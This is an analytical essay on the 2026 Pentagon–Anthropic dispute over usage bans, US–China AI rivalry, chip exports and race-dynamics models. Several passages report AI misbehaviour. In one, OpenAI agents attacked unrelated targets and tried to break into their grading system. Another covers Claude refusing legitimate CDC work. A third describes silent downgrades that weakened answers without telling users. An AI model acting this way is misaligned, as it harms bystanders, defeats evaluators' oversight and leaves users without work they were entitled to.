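The Biden administration also believed it was in a contest, but it still banned some uses of AI outright. In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, which warned that the United States "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not act with "responsible speed". Under a framework issued with it, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, for example, or to remove human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy group EPIC, contrasts the framework's concrete steps with the general promises in the replacement Trump issued.

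Trump's June directive rescinded NSM-25 and its accompanying guidance. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and says it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". The new directive forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", censorship and ideological bias, and it requires agencies to respect the Constitution and privacy law. But a rule against unlawful surveillance, like the "any lawful use" clause, mostly forbids what the law already forbids.

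Two administrations thus faced the same rival and reached opposite conclusions about prohibited uses. Rivalry could still explain the difference if officials had come to believe that China was catching up, since they act on what they believe about the gap, whatever the measurements show. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, three months after NSM-25, and many Americans concluded that China was closer than they had thought. That might have made officials less patient with limits. However, the Pentagon signed with Anthropic six months after R1 came out, which is evidence against this explanation.

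The comparison has its own weakness, because the government made Biden's prohibitions for itself and could change them. They show that a state competing with a rival can accept limits, but not that it will accept them from a private company. The Pentagon's work under Anthropic's terms during both administrations is better evidence on that point.

Outside readers disagree about how to interpret the June directive. The law firm Crowell & Moring told its clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that Trump had ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Michael Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), saw that directive and another from the same week as a turn toward a "more cautious, custodial stance".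 Both could be right, because a government can become more wary of AI companies while loosening the rules on its own use of AI. But the extra caution would be puzzling if speed against China were all that mattered.

### Selling chips to the rival

A government that prioritizes competition with China should be reluctant to sell it advanced AI chips, because China is short of computing power. In its Action Plan, the White House described keeping advanced AI computing power from foreign adversaries as a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security".

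The administration reversed its own limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. It dropped its objection in July, about a week before it published the Action Plan, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth told the armed forces that they were in a race and could not accept suppliers' restrictions. Four days later, the Commerce Department changed its licensing rules to allow the H200 sales.

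David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, defended selling American chips to China on the grounds that it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deny customers to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Trump also kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of the December deal. The remaining controls were not trivial, and as late as November 2026 Ahmed reported that they might push Chinese models further behind. So the chip sales do not prove that officials were insincere about the race with China.

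Officials cited competition with China to justify both blocking chip sales and allowing them, and in each case another consideration decided the policy, such as Nvidia's business, government revenue or a theory about dependence. Competition doesn't determine policy on safety terms either. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that in April Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, used it to argue against the Pentagon, saying its actions were creating uncertainty just when American companies were competing to lead in AI. The administration accepted some loss of advantage over China in order to sell chips, but it rejected two contract terms even though nobody had measured how much they would hinder the military.

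### Does talk of a race change minds?

Even if the rivalry does not cause these decisions, it may make them easier to defend. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested a similar idea in two survey experiments on Americans, reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Earlier polls had found broad opposition to autonomous weapons when they asked about the weapons in isolation. Horowitz varied the circumstances and found that people became significantly more supportive of developing such weapons when they had reason to fear that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They also became much more willing to use them when that would protect American troops.

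The experiments are decent evidence that a rival can weaken support for a limit, and one of Anthropic's two bans was on this kind of weapon. But they are ten years old, and they concerned what the government should build, not whether a supplier may refuse to help. The result about protecting troops also suggests that a war might change opinion even without a long-term rivalry.

Support for rules in general seems firmer. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded to help the United States compete in technology, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. But an ordinary survey question can't show whether a warning about China would have changed the answers. People may also favor government rules but dislike rules made by a company.

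### Cause or permission?

If the United States had no serious competitor in AI, the Pentagon would probably have been slower to adopt commercial models and less dependent on a few private companies. The dispute over usage policies might have come years later or concerned something minor. In that sense, the rivalry helped cause the dispute by making the models valuable enough to fight over.

But once the Pentagon wanted the models, a belief that suppliers should not restrict lawful orders was enough to produce the "any lawful use" clause. Hegseth could have held that belief without a rival, and his predecessors faced the same rival without acting on it. The rivalry explains the penalties even less, since they deprived the Pentagon of a leading model and distracted one of the country's strongest AI companies. The rivalry did give the Pentagon a reason to hurry and a way to justify its urgency.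 It permitted the override more than it caused it, at least in the United States, where nearly all of this evidence comes from.

Rivalry with China would be a much larger part of the explanation if internal documents from the fall of 2025 showed that officials asked for the clause because of something Chinese forces had begun to do with AI. The public record contains no such document.

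## What is the case for setting safety terms aside in a race?

Rivalry with China could justify what officials did when they broke with Anthropic, though they said little about China at the time. No official has set out the whole argument in one place. Hegseth's January memorandum covers speed, and Emil Michael, who took charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, has made most of the other points in interviews. Thayer, whose America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, concentrates on the danger of depending on a supplier. Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, argued in the *New York Times* in 2023 that America's adversaries would not pause for "theatrical debates" about whether to build military AI. Palantir sells software to the Pentagon, so he has money at stake.

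Put together at its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. A rival's armed forces will not let a supplier's safety terms limit their use of AI.
2. Military advantage goes to the side that adopts AI fastest and uses it most fully.
3. A supplier's limits leave commanders unsure whether a system will work, or whether they may use it, in the middle of an operation.
4. Law and military policy already prevent the abuses that worry developers.
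5. The state should therefore accept no limits from a supplier beyond those in the law.

### What an unrestricted rival would gain

Chinese companies probably could not hold the Chinese military to a usage policy, though Beijing accepts some limits of its own. In November 2024, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But a rival's freedom from such limits matters only where the forbidden use would help the rival win.

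Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans puts the United States at little disadvantage by this test, because China gains no military advantage over America by watching Chinese citizens. The best military argument for mass surveillance is that it might expose foreign agents, but investigators can search for suspects without monitoring everyone else.

The ban on lethal autonomous warfare is a more serious drawback, and here Michael did bring up China. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes a podcast in which he imagined the United States having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might not be able to tell what to shoot at, while an autonomous response in space would carry little risk. He also described a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. He wanted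 a partner for this work "who's not going to wig out in the middle".

Human reaction time is a limit, and a military that required a person to approve every shot would lose some of these fights. But the examples are weaker as a case against Anthropic's terms. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has been able to detect, track and fire on incoming missiles by itself since 1980, without a language model. Michael himself also says Anthropic offered exceptions for both the missile and the drone swarm, which would mean the company was willing to allow those defenses, though Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

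The evidence on speed weakens the Pentagon's case. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorized for classified settings. Anthropic, whose terms included the two bans, was first to get that authorization, while some of the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms were still preparing their infrastructure for classified work. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Claude helped plan the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, and US forces used it in the Iran war. Nobody has publicly identified an operation that either ban delayed or prevented.

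However, Michael was mostly worried about future weapons. If swarms of drones run by general-purpose models become decisive, a ban on lethal autonomy could become a military disadvantage. That also depends on the models being reliable enough to attack the right targets. Anthropic said in February that leading systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. The case for full use is therefore stronger for future weapons than for those available in early 2026.

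### Refusals and uncertainty

In March, Fortune also quoted Michael recalling his alarm at what might happen to troops if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during a fight. The best-documented refusals of government work came from the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The court records do not identify the prompts it refused. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological weapons, so an agency that studies dangerous germs might well trigger refusals by accident.

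Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, but evidently not instantly, since an email in the court record describes it as "now almost resolved". A health agency can wait for such a fix more easily than a unit under fire can.

Two courts drew different lessons from such refusals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was looking for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. It found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with the repair. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion", and counted this in the Pentagon's favor. The appeals court's reading is more useful here because it hardly matters to a commander who needs an answer whether a refusal is malicious.

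But the CDC's trouble came from the model's own safeguards, not from either of the two contract bans, so a CDC contract allowing "any lawful use" would not have changed the model's answers. The remedy was a model adapted to the customer, which the Pentagon already had in Claude Gov. Michael seems to accept that some safeguards belong in such a model. "We need the guardrails tuned for military applications," he told reporters in February, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026).

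A limit that the customer doesn't know about is harder to deal with. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of red lines inside the software "that the government isn't aware of". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) also quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". Testing the current version reassures the Pentagon only temporarily, because it will want the next one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's majority as writing that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

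Events in June lent some support to this worry. Fortune (2026) reported on a backlash over silent downgrades in Claude Fable 5, which gave weaker answers to some requests and rejected others. Anthropic said that the limits did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work, and that one purpose was to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this to a government model, but a developer evidently can weaken a model's answers without telling the user.

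A promise to allow all lawful uses would not protect the Pentagon against hidden limits. The government's fear of "model poisoning" would remain under any contract, and the district court took this as a concession that Anthropic would have faced the penalties even if it had signed.

Contract terms also create doubt about whether a use is allowed. A supplier can unsettle a military customer by questioning a use, even if it never acts on the question. The Pentagon's best evidence is that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny, summarizing the appeals court's opinion, says that media reports in the record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as Maduro's capture. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, but the judges found that the dispute left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform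 as needed and intended".

Michael did not think that exceptions could solve this. Pirate Wires quotes him as saying, "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department". On the podcast he added that he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years. No list of exceptions will be complete, but the list does not have to last 20 years. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic ran for two years, and developers replace their models much more often than that.

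An "any lawful use" clause also needs interpreting, since somebody has to decide whether a new use is lawful. Under such a clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers make that decision, inside the chain of command and at any hour. This gives the Pentagon a good reason to resist a term that requires calling the supplier, but less reason to resist a ban whose meaning both sides have settled in advance.

### What Directive 3000.09 does and does not forbid

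Whether a ban adds anything depends on what the existing rules allow. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon already had "lots of regulations" on autonomy. The main one was Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have long described "appropriate" as flexible, and it need not mean that a person approves each attack. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, time and kind of target before launching the weapon.

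The directive also requires the military to test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions and lawyers to review them. Most of these weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three at the development stage. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of this review for an urgent military need.

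Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review. They include systems that protect a staffed base or ship from sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they fire at objects rather than people and an operator supervises them. Michael's laser would probably qualify if someone on the base was awake to supervise it. A missile shield covering the whole country probably would not, but it could go ahead with approval. The directive is therefore compatible with what Michael says he needs, but it is much weaker than Anthropic's ban because it permits lethal autonomous weapons that pass the review.

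The Pentagon wrote the directive and can rewrite it. Congress requires the department to report changes within 30 days of making them, but does not require it to get congressional approval. The law of war is harder to change, and it forbids attacks with any weapon that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians. But no treaty binding the United States specifically bans autonomous weapons.

A contract that takes the government's rules as its limit weakens when the government relaxes those rules. Lawfare makes this point about OpenAI's published contract language, which restricts autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If Hegseth loosens the policy, the contract's restriction loosens too. An ordinary safety term stays the same until both parties agree to change it, so the existing rules do not fully replace such a term.

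### What surveillance law leaves open

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". He also denied wanting autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If both statements are true, Anthropic's two bans would hardly have limited what the Pentagon wanted to do, at least for now.

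Much surveillance of Americans is illegal. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order before the government wiretaps someone inside the country to gather intelligence. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that investigators usually need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company.

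The main gap is information that the government can buy or simply read. Apps collect phone location data, and data brokers sell it. In January 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought such data, including from phones in the United States. The agency did not believe that *Carpenter* required a warrant for a purchase. Under the Pentagon's manual for its intelligence agencies, information that anyone can buy is publicly available, and the agencies may collect publicly available information about Americans if they need it for an authorized mission. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies from avoiding the warrant requirement by buying data, but the bill died in the Senate.

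The size of these collections gave Americans some protection when people had to do the reading. A language model can go through the posts, purchases and movements of millions of people and write a profile of each. The government could build such a program from information it had obtained lawfully, with no new search that would require a warrant. Courts may eventually decide that the profiling is itself a search, but they have not settled the question, and people who don't know that the government has profiled them can hardly sue.

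Michael's account suggests that this gap was part of the dispute. He said on the podcast that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its model. Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, while Michael defended bulk collection. Either the two men meant different things by surveillance, or the Pentagon wanted to keep an option it had no plans to use. A speaker on a Tech Policy Press podcast questioned whether the disputed uses were lawful. If they were not, an "any lawful use" clause would not permit them. But in a secret program, the government's lawyers decide first whether a use is lawful, and a court may never consider the question.

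Congress can close the gap by statute. Many of the detailed limits on military intelligence are in an executive order and the Pentagon's own manual, which the president and the Pentagon can change. The claim that the law already restrains abuse is therefore right about wiretaps but weak for bulk data, where AI makes the most difference.

### Proposals for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a more radical conclusion from the rivalry in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build superhuman AI. He thought that startups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a private chief executive should not command a technology of such military importance. Companies might still take part through defense contracts or a joint venture.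 He also hoped the US would be far enough ahead of China to have time for safety work. Under such an arrangement, the government would set any limits itself and would have no outside supplier's terms to set aside.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such a project would alarm China and invite sabotage. The Trump administration mostly left frontier models to private companies. The Genesis Mission, which it launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, is an Energy Department program for using AI in science. As of December 2026, private companies still build the leading models, though Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed.

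Money is one likely reason for the government to seek an "any lawful use" clause rather than take over AI development. Michael told an industry audience in February that America's leading AI companies were together investing a trillion dollars over several years. A government that took over would have to find that money itself, or persuade investors to keep paying for something they no longer controlled. The clause is far cheaper, because it gives the Pentagon freedom over how it uses a model while private investors pay to build it. But the company still does the training, so the Pentagon still has to trust the company, a problem that a government project was partly meant to solve.

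### The argument that needs no race

Michael's most persuasive objection to Anthropic's terms would apply even if the country had no rivals. He told reporters that Congress writes laws, the president signs them and agencies write regulations, so it "is not democratic" for a company to impose policies beyond what Congress has passed. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise wrote in the post reported by MeriTalk that military authority does not belong to "a tech company". Thayer argues that officials accountable to the public, rather than "profit-seeking corporations", should set the terms of war. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the appeals court majority as saying that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

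Voters can remove a president but not Dario Amodei. If a company's terms decided how the country fights, that lack of accountability would be a serious objection even to sensible terms. The objection would be just as serious if the company wanted a more aggressive military.

But a company that declines to sell something has not made policy for anyone else. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government did not have to buy it. Thayer accepts that, but objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". That danger is real, but Anthropic is a poor example of it, because the company had its two bans in place from the start and the Pentagon asked to change the terms.

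The appeal to Congress is also weaker than Michael made it sound. Congress has not required suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Hegseth did that in a memorandum, and the Pentagon wrote its own directive on autonomous weapons. Hegseth answers to an elected president, which gives his decision a democratic standing that Amodei's lacks, but it is still not a decision by Congress. Stephanie Pell, speaking on a Brookings podcast, called a fight between Amodei and the Pentagon "a terrible way to make public policy" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Her criticism applies to both sides, and a statute would address it better than a victory for either.

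By itself, the argument from democratic authority supports only the government's right to refuse a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, which hardly anyone disputes. The stronger claim, that the government must never accept such terms, also depends on the supplier being too important to do without. Rivalry could make a supplier that important. If only one company had a model good enough to keep up with China, its refusal would work much like a veto. Anthropic came closest to that position while Claude was the only model cleared for classified work. But by early March, according to Michael, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

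## What is the case that a race makes safety terms more important?

The Pentagon's critics argue that precautions need the most protection when competition is fiercest, because competitors who fear losing give up precautions they would otherwise keep. The Pentagon's defenders draw the opposite conclusion, that a country in a race cannot safely accept limits its rival lacks. The pressure to drop precautions is called race dynamics. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a short mathematical model of this pressure, and papers on AI competition still cite it.

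### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

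Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing to a rival whose AI works. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level s, its rival has two options:

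- It can stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability s, and that outcome is worth 1 − e to the rival, so the rival can expect s(1 − e).
- It can overtake. To close the gap, it has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. It then wins, and because its own success is worth 1, it can expect just under s − Δ.

The rival stays behind as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

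With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Staying behind and overtaking are then each worth about 0.2 to the rival. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, staying behind would be worth 0.3 and overtaking almost 0.4, so the rival would cut its own precautions and win the race. With an enmity of 1, the rival gains nothing from the leader's success and will overtake if it has any chance of succeeding itself. The leader's safety level then cannot exceed its lead of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

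| Leader's lead | Safety at enmity 0.25 | Safety at enmity 0.5 | Safety at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In the paper's model, a team with no rival would choose complete safety. Teams give up safety only because a rival might get ahead, not because they are reckless or confused. Extra competitors raise the risk of disaster because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two teams. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and enmity is 1, the paper's formula gives an 83% chance of disaster with two teams and 92% with five. Nobody can measure enmity or a lead in these units, so the percentages are only illustrations, and the direction of these effects is more believable than their size.

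### From building AI to using it

The model describes how AI is built, whereas a safety term limits what customers do with AI that already exists. A ban in a usage policy doesn't slow down training. Anthropic kept both of its bans and in September was still "currently winning that AI race," according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), an essay otherwise critical of the company. The model therefore cannot show that Anthropic's terms made Claude safer, or that dropping them would help the United States build better AI.

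The same incentive applies to armed forces, which can also race to put AI into use and might drop precautions such as testing, human approval and a supplier's bans on certain uses. When Hegseth wrote in January that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", he made much the same choice as a team in the model with high enmity and a small lead. As in the model, a failure could hurt both sides, for example if an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong target and started a war that neither government wanted.

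Surveillance fits the model badly. If the Pentagon used Claude to watch Americans, the harm would fall on Americans, and China would have no reason to regret it. The ban on domestic surveillance therefore needs a justification other than the risk of a disaster shared by both countries.

The model also supports part of the Pentagon's case. A leader that insists on more safety than Δ/e loses the race, and then only the rival's precautions matter. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology or merging projects, instead of advising one team to restrain itself. They think better coordination might allow the teams to agree on more safety than they would choose separately. A ban by a supplier in one country neither reduces enmity nor improves coordination.

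The paper's payoffs also imply a result more favorable to one-sided limits, which the paper does not discuss. With the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, a leader that could bind itself to complete safety would lose, but its rival would only have to cut its own safety to just under 0.8 to win. The chance of disaster would be about 20% instead of 60%. The leader would do about as well as before, because the lower risk would offset the fact that a rival's success is worth half as much to it as its own. At an enmity of 1, though, the leader would get nothing from a rival's success. One-sided restraint can therefore make sense for a state that fears an accident more than second place, but not for one that considers second place as bad as a disaster.

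A promise not to cut safety precautions is hard to keep in a race, because a leader that could take the promise back would do better by cutting a few precautions and winning. A contract with a supplier makes the promise a little harder to take back, because replacing the supplier takes time. The Pentagon took about six months to replace Anthropic.

### Do developers know where their models fail?

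Anthropic justified its ban on lethal autonomous warfare partly by what it had learned from training and testing Claude. A race makes that knowledge more useful, because a hurried customer has less time to find the model's faults itself.

Events in 2026 support the warning that the models are unreliable. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the system grading them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company.

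An agent that picks its own targets would be especially dangerous in charge of a weapon. The incident happened five months after Anthropic told the Pentagon that leading systems were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, so better models had not solved the problem.

But the same incident weakens the claim that developers know where their models fail. OpenAI had better access to its agents than anyone else, and it presumably did not expect them to attack another company. Developers know how they trained a model and what it did in their tests, but they know less about what it will do in a new setting. A battlefield is very unfamiliar to a company that cannot see the Pentagon's prompts.

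A developer can also share its knowledge without controlling how the customer uses the product, and a warning is enough if the customer lacks only information. The developer can give the Pentagon its test results, explain the weaknesses and let the Pentagon decide, much as an aircraft maker tells pilots how fast they can safely fly. The Pentagon also runs its own evaluations, and its directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing.

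In a race, a warning is not enough, because the customer already has the information and is under pressure to ignore it. This is the best reason to put the limit in a contract. The same reasoning suggests that the ban should be temporary. If it lapsed once a model passed a test both sides had agreed on, it would protect against haste without giving the developer a permanent say. It would also make the developer prove that its worry really was about reliability.

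### The cost of punishing a supplier

A country that depends on private companies for its AI may hurt itself by punishing one of them, and the harm matters more the closer its rival is. Four technology trade groups that are not parties to the case made this argument to the D.C. Circuit in April, in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

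The trade groups noted that since 1994 Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable, because this is quicker and cheaper than commissioning new ones. Commercial products usually come with commercial terms. The groups argued that if an agency can respond to a dispute over those terms by finding that the seller endangers national security, companies will "rationally recalculate" whether to sell to the government at all. They added that treating an American company like a foreign adversary would encourage China's efforts to export its own AI.

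They also described burdens on other companies. Contractors use Claude to write code, and often cannot later identify the lines it wrote, let alone remove them. Some use it to test whether their products meet the government's security standards. Even a contractor that never sold Claude therefore had to work out whether Claude had been used in any of its work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic had broad support in the D.C. Circuit, though the court ruled for the Pentagon. The docket lists briefs on Anthropic's side from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. Another came from a group that included the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, and ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology. At least some people whose careers focus on the military or China evidently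 did not think that competition required the designation. But the number of supporters is weak evidence, and many of them had interests of their own. The trade groups' members sell on commercial terms, and other AI companies could be designated next.

So far the predicted damage to the American AI industry is hard to find. By early March, according to Michael, the three other leading developers had agreed to the Pentagon's terms. The designation had not crippled Anthropic either. Karpf wrote in September that the company had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The clearest losses were to the Pentagon, which gave up a leading model, and to the contractors.

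The trade groups may still be right in the long run. A start-up that decides never to bid for defense work does not appear in the statistics, and a supplier with a smaller commercial business than Anthropic's might not have survived. But officials could answer that making a harsh example of one supplier also helps the government, because it discourages others from setting their own conditions.

Even if the trade groups are right, their argument applies only to the penalty. If the Pentagon had let the contract lapse and bought from a competitor, hardly any of the harms they describe would have followed, and Anthropic's two bans would still have stopped applying to the Pentagon's systems. Rivalry with China is a good reason not to treat a domestic supplier as an enemy, but it doesn't follow that the government should accept the supplier's terms.

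### Would China loosen its limits in response?

In a security dilemma, a state takes steps to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in 1950. In the case of autonomous weapons, the argument is that American planners drop a limit because they fear that China has none. Chinese planners cannot tell whether the new American drones are for defense, so they assume they are for attack and hurry their own weapons into service. Both countries then face faster and less thoroughly tested weapons, and their commanders have less time to correct a mistake.

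Whether American restraint could prevent this depends on which game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so restraint only gives the other side an advantage. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained too, and races only because it doubts that the other will hold back.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the prisoner's dilemma as a formula. A country's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. If safety work slows a country down, a country that pauses for safety while its rival races becomes less secure, so both cut safety to the lowest level they can get away with. This is the best argument against one-sided limits, and it holds even if neither government is foolish.

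However, the security formula has no term for a disaster that would harm both countries. The paper leaves it out on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while losing control of AI lies in the future. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, include such a disaster and reach the opposite conclusion. People justify a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by assuming that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman start from the same assumptions. But a state that expects its rival to gain such an advantage has reason to attack first. And if states care most about survival, they should be very reluctant to build something they might not control. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, and that cooperation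 is achievable.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models both fears. A government either pauses or accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe by racing, and the loser of a race becomes subordinate to the winner. Self-interest can still lead both governments to a moratorium, depending on how bad each thinks defeat would be compared with a catastrophe. This comparison is roughly equivalent to enmity in the 2013 model. Officials' estimates matter more here than the true numbers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seems unacceptable.

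These papers concern AI much more powerful than anything in the Pentagon's contracts. The security dilemma also gives only limited support to Anthropic's terms. China has no reason to feel threatened by surveillance of Americans, so the argument doesn't apply to the ban on it. A ban on autonomous weapons could reassure Beijing, but only if Beijing could check that the Pentagon was complying, and foreign governments cannot inspect a contract for classified work. Hegseth, however, announced the "any lawful use" policy in a public memorandum, so Chinese officials could read that the Pentagon was dropping limits they could never have verified. A law or a joint statement, like the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, would send a clearer signal than a private company's usage policy.

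### Amodei's case for competing within limits

In January 2026, during the negotiations with the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted the race but still defended the limits. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that China's ruling party has the clearest path to an AI-run dictatorship and that democracies must be able to defeat such states. He wanted to block chip sales to China and supply AI to American and allied forces. But he wanted to arm democracies only "carefully and within limits", comparing democracies to an immune system that can turn on the body. His rule was to use AI for national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

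He treated AI differently from other weapons because it needs so few people. A government that wants to repress its citizens has always needed soldiers, police and informers, and some of them refuse. With AI, it would not need their cooperation. He gave the example of a government that records every conversation in public places. He thought this might well be constitutional, and that a model could work out the loyalties of most citizens from the recordings.

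The purpose of competing with China provides an argument for the surveillance ban that the race model could not. If that purpose is to avoid living under a system like China's, a surveillance program at home defeats part of it. A more intense rivalry also makes such a program easier to justify as a temporary necessity. Katzke and Futerman list damage to liberal democracy as one of the three main risks of a race, along with war and loss of control.

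Amodei was less sure about autonomous weapons. He said they had legitimate uses in defending democracies but asked for great caution. His main fear was that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. This danger is different from the unreliability that Anthropic stressed to the Pentagon, and better models would make it worse. Anthropic therefore has a reason to keep the ban even after its models become reliable, which gives the Pentagon a reason to doubt that the ban would ever end.

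The essay gives less support to a company's right to set the limits. Amodei supported new laws to protect civil liberties, and perhaps a constitutional amendment. He suggested that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee the most powerful systems. He also said that AI companies might abuse AI to seize power, and admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to say. His account implies that a usage policy is a stopgap until lawmakers act. It might still be useful, since legislation takes years and the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of their release.

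### How officials answered the calls to slow down

In late summer 2026, the argument about race dynamics turned to how fast companies should build AI, the subject of the 2013 model. In August, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics quickly responded, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, that the companies wanted rules that would favor themselves, were naive about China, and were asking Washington to stop work they could stop on their own.

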